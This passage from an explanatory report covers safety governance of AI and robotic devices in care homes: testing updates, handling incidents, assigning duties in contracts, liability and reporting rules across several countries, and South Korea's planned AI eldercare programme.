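The FDA recommends that the labelling of a device with a change control plan disclose the plan, describe the updates made under it and explain how users will hear about them. The manufacturer might do this through revised instructions or a version history. According to the December 2024 guidance, as reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, users should also know that an update may change the device's performance, inputs or use.

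A version history on a supplier's website is little help to a night carer. The FDA allows update plans to include automatic and site-specific updates, so two homes could have different versions of the same product. The contract should require the supplier to tell a named person before each update what will change, and to leave time for testing. Emergency security fixes may have to be installed before the home can test them, but the supplier can still send a notice the same day.

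The version number should appear on the screen as well as in the log. Shojaei and colleagues recommend that hospitals verify the version after an update and document basic checks that the system's output remains consistent under local conditions. If the update changes a decision threshold, the hospital should also record who approved it, what they checked and any temporary safeguards.

If a medication adviser runs on another company's language model, that company may replace the model while the adviser's own version number stays the same. The contract should require the supplier to keep the underlying model at a named version, or at least to report any change.

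The monthly test with 50 stored cases provides a check that does not depend on the supplier's honesty or attention. If an update changes 5% of answers, the chance that at least one of the 50 will change is:

*1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> = 92%*

With only ten cases, the chance would be 40%. A monthly test can still leave a change unnoticed for weeks, so the home might run a few high-risk cases daily and the full set once a month.

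### Routine changes that broke the software

Older decision-support software, which follows fixed rules, shows how long such a fault can last. In 2016, Adam Wright and colleagues described four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One involved an alert reminding doctors to check thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The alert stopped working for patients starting the drug when another system changed the drug's internal code. The records of patients already taking it kept the old code, so the number of alerts fell gradually and nobody noticed for years.

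At the same hospital, an upgrade to the patient-record software had the opposite effect and produced many false alerts. The researchers also ran a small survey of chief medical information officers. Of the respondents, 93% had experienced at least one such malfunction, and two thirds experienced them at least once a year.

A weekly count like Mayo Clinic's would catch a sudden stop in alerts but could miss a slow decline. If alerts fall by 3% a week, no single week looks unusual, yet the number more than halves in six months. The home should also compare each month's count with the same month a year earlier.

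Branden Lee and colleagues reported in JAMA Health Forum in August 2025 that 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised up to November 2024 were linked to a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. These figures do not show how many faults came from updates. They also omit unnoticed faults, and a recall may mean only a software correction.

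In 2024 the US company Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a faulty update to the iPhone app for its insulin pump, which adjusts its own dose. The app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery and could shut the pump down unexpectedly. By mid-April the FDA had received 224 reports of injuries and none of deaths. Testing only the dosing calculations would have missed the problem, but leaving the pump and phone connected overnight might have revealed it.

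### An update that fixes eight errors and adds six

Suppose the supplier of a medication adviser offers a new version. The home's pharmacist tests both versions on 200 stored cases with agreed answers. The old version gets 188 right and the new one 190, so accuracy rises from 94% to 95%. The total hides most of what has changed:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 182 | 6 |
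| Old version wrong | 8 | 4 |

The versions differ on only 14 cases, with eight improvements and six new errors. If they were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Any result other than seven each would be at least as uneven as eight to six, and the chance of that is:

*1 − C(14,7) / 2<sup>14</sup> = 1 − 3,432 / 16,384 = 79%*

The test therefore provides almost no evidence that the new version is more accurate. Some of the differences may just be normal variation between runs. If the old version changes its answer in 3% of cases from one run to the next, that alone would account for six of the differences, so the pharmacist should look for errors that recur over several runs.

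Suppose all 14 differences recur. Of the eight corrected errors, six concerned vitamin tablets and two concerned laxatives. Three of the six new errors are just as minor, but in the other three the software recommends a full dose of a blood thinner for a resident with failing kidneys, who could bleed dangerously. The old version was right for all 20 such residents in the test set. The new version's error rate in this group is 15%, with a plausible range of about 5% to 36%.

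The home should not release this version for general use. Eight better answers about vitamins and laxatives do not make up for three new errors that could cause a serious bleed. If the update had instead fixed eight errors, including the serious ones, and introduced six trivial ones, the home should release it, even though the totals would be the same.

This update would have passed under a plan that set targets only for overall accuracy. A subgroup comparison like Fibresolve's could have revealed the problem, but only if kidney disease was one of the subgroups. Before testing, the home should write its own rule, such as blocking the release until the supplier has corrected any new error that could cause serious harm.

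Keeping the old version also has drawbacks. Its 12 errors remain, and the update may include a security fix that the home needs. But nurses may have learned to ignore the old version's advice on vitamins, while they have had good reason to trust its advice on blood thinners. A new error about blood thinners is therefore more likely to reach a resident than a familiar one about vitamins.

Ideally, the supplier would provide the security fix separately. If it can't, the home could install the update but hide all advice on blood thinners, and have the pharmacist review those prescriptions by hand. The contract should also require the supplier to keep the old version available for a set period, such as 90 days, so the home can go back to it.

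When the supplier sends a corrected version, the pharmacist should run all 200 cases again, because the correction may have broken something else. She also needs some new cases of kidney disease, because the supplier has seen the three failures and could have fixed those without fixing the underlying problem.

### Returning a device to use after an incident

Suppose that at 21:40 on a Friday a transfer robot tightens its grip while lowering a man into a chair, and bruises his ribs. The home should take these steps in order:

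1. Make the man safe, check his injuries and get medical help.
2. Isolate the robot and label it "do not use".
3. Save the logs before anyone resets it.
4. Find the cause.
5. Test the repair and the robot's other safety controls.
6. Sign a decision to return it to use, restrict it or withdraw it.

The first step, freeing him, takes priority over preserving evidence. If the worker has to move the robot's arms to do it, she should write down afterwards where they were. If the robot can be lowered manually without a reset, she can free him without erasing anything.

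Isolating the robot is harder if 12 residents need it the next morning. Someone will be tempted to restart it to see whether it works, so the shift leader should arrange the manual hoist and a second worker that night. She also has to decide whether to isolate other robots of the same model. Unlike a torn strap, a software fault may affect every machine with that version, and those machines should stay out of use until the manufacturer can rule out such a fault.

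A care robot's logs can disappear even if nobody touches it. If the robot stores its last 500 events and records 40 an hour while switched on, it will overwrite the record of an incident after 12.5 hours. Switching it off may save the log or erase it, depending on the design. When a care home buys a robot, it should get the manufacturer's instructions for preserving the log and keep them with the machine.

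Before anyone resets the robot, a worker should photograph its screen and the position of its arms, and note the software version, the settings and any difference between its clock and the real time. Once the home has a copy of the log, it should disconnect the robot from the network so that a remote update can't alter the evidence. For software on a supplier's servers, the manager should ask the supplier in writing to preserve the model version, the inputs and the outputs.

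The manufacturer will usually lead the search for a technical cause, while the home documents what happened to the resident. Shojaei and colleagues advise against local fixes during the investigation. A worker who turned down the robot's grip force might think she had solved the problem, but she would have changed the evidence and might cause the robot to drop the next person. (Reports to the authorities are a separate duty with their own deadlines.)

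If the manufacturer takes corrective action under the MDR, it must send users a field safety notice that identifies the affected versions, the risk and what to do. The home may have to install an update, go back to an earlier version or stop using one function. The supplier needs a current address for a named person and a deputy, so that someone still receives the notice if a manager has left.

Sometimes the engineer finds no fault. If the robot grips too hard once in 500 transfers, 20 test transfers have only a 4% chance of reproducing the problem, so 20 successful tests are weak evidence that the robot is safe. Without a known cause, the home should keep the robot out of use or add a safeguard that would work whatever the cause, such as a manufacturer-fitted mechanical limit on the grip.

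After the repair, the tests should include the matching re-check from the table and a re-enactment of the incident with a mannequin. If the worker had trouble reaching the stop, the staff also need another drill. Someone other than the person who made the repair should sign the decision, which should record the cause, the tests, the software version and any restrictions. The manager can then remove the label and tell every shift what has changed.

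The man with the bruised ribs, or his representative, should also hear what went wrong and what the home has done about it. He may still refuse the robot after it has passed every test, and staff should then keep moving him with the manual hoist.

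## Assigning responsibility and keeping the duties in force

Returning a robot to use after an incident can involve its manufacturer, a maintenance contractor, the care home and a doctor. All of them may do their own work well and still miss a test that each expected another to run.

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer tests a lift's stop button at the factory in January. In June a contractor replaces the battery, checks the brakes and puts a dated sticker on the frame. The home's manager sees the sticker and assumes the contractor also tested the button, but the service contract doesn't mention that test. A wire behind the button breaks in July, and nobody finds out until October, when a worker presses the button with a resident in the sling. The factory certificate, service record and sticker are all accurate, but none of them shows a test of the button after January.

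### One name for each duty

To prevent this, every duty needs a single owner, assigned in writing before the device arrives. The table includes the commissioner, which is the council or health body that pays for the care.

| Duty | Owner | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Design the stop and state its limits | Manufacturer | The limits are in a manual that night staff never see |
| Service and repair the device | Maintenance contractor | The contract covers the motors but not the software |
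| Test the stop every month | Named person at the home | The home thinks that servicing includes it |
| Give notice of updates | Manufacturer | The notice goes to a manager who has left |
| Judge each piece of advice | Clinician who signs the prescription | Nobody tells the clinician that the advice came from software |
| Keep enough staff for the fallback | Home | The budget assumes that sensors have replaced them |
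| Pay a fee that covers those staff | Commissioner | The fee falls when the home buys sensors |

After the death of the person whose hoist and lowering device both failed, HSE told providers to agree on maintenance when they supply the equipment. They should settle who owns and maintains the hoist, what the user checks before each use, how to raise a concern and where the records are kept. Each hoist should also have its own identification number. Pressing the stop button would fit among the user's checks, but it needs to be written into them.

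Cohen and colleagues divide responsibility among manufacturer, institution and clinician, but warn that this may make all three feel less responsible. They want a named owner for each audit.

Britain's switch to digital phone lines includes a useful safeguard. The UK government's telecare plan aims to prevent a care line from going dead during a fall at night because nobody made sure it worked. According to Comms Council UK (2025), phone companies may not move a telecare user to a digital line until the company, the customer or the telecare service confirms that the user has a working, compatible device. If all three forget, the user stays on the old line. However, a confused customer could still give the confirmation. Under a stricter version, a care home could take a lift out of use on the first of each month until the named person has signed for its stop test.

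### Who pays when a duty fails

A hospital that hires a contractor usually keeps its legal duty to the patient. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) summarises a legal expert panel's conclusion that NHS trusts using AI keep a "non-delegable" duty of care. The panel's statement isn't binding, but in 2013 the UK Supreme Court, ruling on a school swimming lesson, named care home residents as likely to be owed the same kind of duty. A private care home should therefore expect to compensate a harmed resident first, then try to recover the money from the contractor or manufacturer.

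NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, considers the organisation that treated the patient far more likely to face a claim than the AI's developer. It advises NHS bodies to require the manufacturer to hold enough indemnity cover, and to agree on a clear route for recovering costs. A body that accepts the risk itself may take on extra liability. Private care homes need the same terms, and their cover has to come from their own insurers.

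English courts judge clinicians by the Bolam test, which asks whether a responsible body of fellow professionals would have acted the same way. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, argues in *"Widening gulf" between AI and the law* (2026) that clinicians could bear all the legal responsibility for harm involving AI. Healthcare Management's *Clinicians 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence claims* reports the reasoning that most AI falls outside the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so the Act's strict rules on defective products may not apply to AI makers. Medical Protection has a financial interest, since it pays for its members' defence, but the concern is still reasonable for a nurse who had 30 seconds to check a recommendation.

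EU law is about to become more favourable to injured people. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* explains that the directive includes duties to disclose evidence, and that courts can presume a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It covers only products that reach the market after that date. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in February 2025, so claims based on a care home's or clinician's negligence still depend on national law.

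### Contract terms that outlast the sale

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the MHRA, wants sales contracts to state the risk controls that each side has promised. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports its reason: without this, frontline staff may be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The figures in these sample terms are invented:

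| Subject | What the home should ask for |
|---|---|
| Changes | 30 days' notice to two named people; same-day notice of emergency fixes |
| Logs | Within 24 hours, a copy of the inputs, outputs, stops and software version for any incident |
| Tests | An engineer at each six-monthly load test; a trial copy of each update |
| Response | A person on the phone within 15 minutes at any hour; a replacement lift within 24 hours, weekends included |
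| Suspension | The right to stop using the product at once on safety grounds, with no fee while a fault keeps it out of use |
| End of life | Parts and security updates for ten years; two years' warning before support ends |
| Supplier failure | Stops and manual controls that work without the supplier's servers; manuals and data in the home's possession |

A "next working day" response time is common, but it can mean a long wait. If a lift fails at 18:00 on a Friday and the engineer arrives at 17:00 on Monday, the home goes without it for 71 hours. If 12 residents each need six transfers a day, staff would have to do 216 transfers over three days with a manual hoist and a second worker. At five minutes each, those transfers would take 18 hours of the second worker's time.

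A supplier may resist sharing logs by arguing that its algorithm is a trade secret. The home can answer that it needs the record of what happened to a resident, not the source code. The court in the nH Predict case made a similar distinction when it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the program but not its code. NHS Resolution also advises recording which tools and versions were in use and why staff followed or overrode a recommendation.

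Software support often ends before the machine wears out. A lift's frame might last ten years while the supplier maintains its software for five, leaving the home with a working lift that runs insecure software. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require at least five years of security updates for most connected products expected to last that long, but it excludes medical devices. The home should ask whether staff can keep using the lift with the AI permanently off.

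A care home may have no practical way to enforce a support contract once the supplier is insolvent. In December 2024 the US company Embodied told owners of Moxie, a companion robot for children, that it was closing and that the robot would stop working without the company's servers. It later released software that let technically minded owners run the robot from a computer at home, but few care homes could do that. A home should therefore collect the manuals, passwords and data at delivery and refresh its copy of the data every month.

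A contract can also set a sum that the supplier pays when a promised control fails. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whose author runs a compliance consultancy, argues that a buyer can learn more from such a pledge than from a polished document, because a supplier with an unreliable fallback would lose money on the pledge. The argument rests on a theoretical model and on the assumption that the supplier can pay. English courts refuse to enforce a sum out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest. A payment of £500 a day for a missing lift should be enforceable if extra staff cost about that much, but £50,000 a day probably would not be.

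### Reporting serious harm

Several authorities may need to hear about the same injury. These are the main duties when a device may have caused serious harm:

| Place | Who reports | What, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Manufacturer of a medical device | Serious incident, to the national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
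| EU | Hospital or care home | Depends on national law; in Germany, suspected serious incidents, to the federal authority | In Germany, without delay |
| Great Britain | Manufacturer of a medical device | Serious incident, to the MHRA | The same 15, 10 and 2 days |
| Great Britain | Employer | Work-related deaths, certain injuries and the failure of a hoist's load-bearing parts, to HSE or the local council | Without delay, with a full report within 10 days |
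| England | Care home | A resident's death or serious injury, to the CQC | Without delay |
| US | Hospital or nursing home | Death, to the FDA and manufacturer; serious injury, to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| US | Manufacturer of a medical device | Death, serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either, to the FDA | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |

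A US nursing home that suspects abuse or neglect behind a serious injury has only two hours to tell the state.

The manufacturer's reporting period starts when it learns of the incident. If a home in the EU takes 12 days to tell the manufacturer about a broken hip, the authority may not hear until day 27. When the AI Act's high-risk duties start, deployers will have to tell the manufacturer about a serious incident immediately, and then tell the authorities. For AI in medical devices, the Act will require manufacturers to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law, because the MDR already covers injuries.

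None of the device rules covers a fall detector that only alerts staff. If such a detector misses a fall in an English care home, the CQC hears about the injured resident, but no rule requires anyone to warn other homes that use the same detector. The contract should make the supplier warn its other customers.

### How much goes unreported

Care providers often fail to report falls even when they are required to. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services, found that 43% of the falls that put residents in hospital with major injuries were missing from the residents' assessments. The office's earlier *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) put the figure at 55% for agencies that care for people at home.

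The government uses nursing homes' own assessments to publish their fall rates, which gives the homes a reason to leave falls out. If one home reports all 20 of its serious falls and another of the same size reports 57% of its 30, the second shows 17 falls and looks safer. For-profit, chain-owned and larger homes under-reported more often, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nursing homes fail to report 43% of most serious falls*.

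These reports were about residents, and reports on devices may well be less complete, since staff have to suspect the device first. In Britain, staff and the public can report a faulty medical device through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, but Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes that many clinicians don't know it covers AI. This finding comes from the National Commission's call for evidence, which drew 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that respondents also described under-reporting and inconsistent reports. People who answer such a call tend to have strong views, so the responses can't show how common the problem is.

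The American method is easy to copy. Once a quarter, someone at the home can compare the list of residents who went to hospital with the incident log and the detector's records. A broken hip that appears only on the hospital list is an unreported injury and probably a fall the detector missed.

### South Korea's unanswered question

South Korea is about to test AI care nationwide but has not settled who is liable when the AI misses an emergency. The health ministry presented its plan on 6 October 2026, citing a projected shortage of 990,000 care workers by 2043. "AI is not meant to replace people," the minister said (Hwang, 2026, *Korea plans round-the-clock AI eldercare from 2028*).

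The ministry will test the system in 400 households and 12 care facilities in 2027, according to OhmyNews' *홀몸 어르신 24시간 살피고, '원클릭' 복지 신청... AI 돌봄 시대 연다*. Expansion through public care services begins in 2028. Segye Ilbo's *AI가 그린 미래 복지… 24시간 건강 살피고 로봇이 돌봄케어* reports that the budget will rise from 25.6 billion won this year to 69.1 billion next year.

Older people in the programme will depend heavily on the technology. Carers now typically visit once or twice a week for up to an hour, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea turns to AI, robots to tackle looming care worker shortage* (2026). Even two hours of visits leave 166 of the week's 168 hours to the sensors. In care facilities, smart diapers and motion sensors are to replace the rounds staff make every two hours at night. The ministry also wants to detect a crisis at home within one hour instead of up to six, a target 신 describes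 in *복지부, AI로 5년 뒤 복지사각지대 발굴률 70%로…위기상황 감지 '1시간' 목표*, but faster detection helps only if somebody is free to go to the house.

If the AI misses a warning sign, the fault could lie with the developer, the service operator or the care workers, and perhaps also with the institutions that train them or the local government in charge. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the published request for proposals does not divide legal liability among them. Seo Min-su, who heads the ministry's welfare AI policy division, says this is a matter for legislation, not ethics guidelines. Seo believes guidelines can't assign liability uniformly because every failure has a different cause, and that the rules may become more precise as courts decide cases.

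Song Moon-sun, a research professor at Kangnam University, says that older and disabled people can hardly prove a defect in a complex algorithm on their own. Local governments could call themselves mere distributors, and manufacturers could blame the user or withhold records as trade secrets. Song thinks "AI care liability insurance" is worth considering to make sure manufacturers meet their responsibilities.

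A tender can specify who watches for dead sensors, who visits the house and who keeps the records, although Seo is right that it can't determine in advance who caused a particular accident. A court would need to know who held those duties anyway, and Britain's telecare guidance already advises buyers to settle them at the bidding stage. Another Korean ministry similarly plans to discuss terms of use for "AI for Everyone", a state-backed chatbot programme, that would make the companies receive complaints, investigate them and handle compensation, according to 서 (2026), in *정부, '모두의 AI' 피해 책임 '이용약관'에 명시 추진⋯이용내역 공개하는 쪽으로*. The ministry is also considering giving users access to their records.

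Insurance would solve only part of the problem that Song describes. Ordinary liability insurance ensures that money is available once someone has established fault, but establishing fault is the hardest step for an injured person. A no-fault scheme would pay whenever the system missed an emergency it was supposed to detect, and would leave the companies and the state to argue about the cause among themselves. It would cost more because it would also cover failures that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

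The timetable is another weakness. The ministry plans to introduce ethics guidelines and legal changes in 2027, the year of the trial, and to open a centre in 2028 to monitor the AI's performance and errors. The first 400 households may therefore use the system before the centre opens.

### What inspectors look at

In England, CQC inspectors apply the same regulations to hospitals and care homes. They can ask whether equipment is suitable and well maintained, whether there are enough trained staff, and whether managers find and correct their own failings. Inspectors can easily spot a missing hoist examination, but they would probably discover that a night worker can't suspend the fall detector only if they asked her to demonstrate it.

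In the United States, state inspectors visit nursing homes at least every 15 months to check for accident hazards, unsafe equipment and faulty call systems. Hospital inspectors also look at equipment maintenance. None of these checks specifically covers whether staff can overrule AI.

In 2016 an English court fined the care charity St Anne's Community Services £190,000 for failing to provide safe care, after a resident fell from a shower chair, broke his neck and died. The CQC, the regulator that brought the case, could bring the same charge over a death in a transfer robot whose emergency stop nobody had tested.

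Cases about a care home's control of AI are hard to find, and the closest involves a supplier. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination" rate below one in 100,000, and the state alleged that its accuracy claims were misleading. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain its accuracy figures to customers. A hospital would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

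The National Commission wants Britain to be able to fine manufacturers that break the rules. It also found that many makers of AI devices place their own products in class I, so regulators know little about the risks. The government has yet to respond, according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

### Can a small home carry all this?

In a 20-bed home, the registered manager may be responsible for testing the emergency stop, reading update notices, reporting injuries and deciding whether to withdraw a device. If she works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks, she is present for 1,840 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 21%. When she is away, either a deputy is responsible for these duties or nobody is.

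Even without specialists, staff at a small home can press the buttons, hold a night drill, keep the override log and report an injury the same day. But the home can't realistically judge a new version of a language model or negotiate with a large supplier.

Shared services could take on that second kind of work. According to NHS England's *Shift to Standards Assurance Supplier Pays Model for DSCR Suppliers* (2026), suppliers of digital care records in England will pay from October 2027 for the central checks on their products that the government now funds. A similar scheme for fall detectors and medication advisers would spare each home from repeating the same review. Suppliers would pass on the cost, and the checkers would need protection from the companies that fund them. A public body could, for instance, assign the work.

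Joint buying could improve the contracts. ESPO's *Technology Enabled Care Products and Services* is a purchasing framework that covers fall detectors, alarms and monitoring centres. A similar framework could set the terms on logs, notice and suspension once for all buyers. Homes could also share a safety officer on call at night. If 100 homes each rang twice a month, the service would take about seven calls a day, enough to justify one experienced person on each shift.

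Insurers are well placed to help. In Britain, engineers who work for insurers already carry out many of the six-monthly hoist examinations, and they could add the emergency-stop and software checks to the same visit. An insurer that covers hundreds of homes would also notice a recurring fault sooner than any single home would.

But an insurer that raises premiums after every reported incident gives homes a reason not to report incidents, as published fall rates do. Discounts for evidence of testing would work better. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that exclusions for generative AI appeared in January 2026, so some insurers may not want to cover the risk at all. Before a home switches on a medication adviser, it should get written confirmation that its policy covers harm from the software's advice.

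Where no such help exists, a small home should buy only equipment it can look after. A care worker can learn in an afternoon the duties for a powered hoist with a stop button, manual lowering and no AI. An AI medication adviser that updates itself every month needs a pharmacist to test it, and a home that can't find one should not buy the product.
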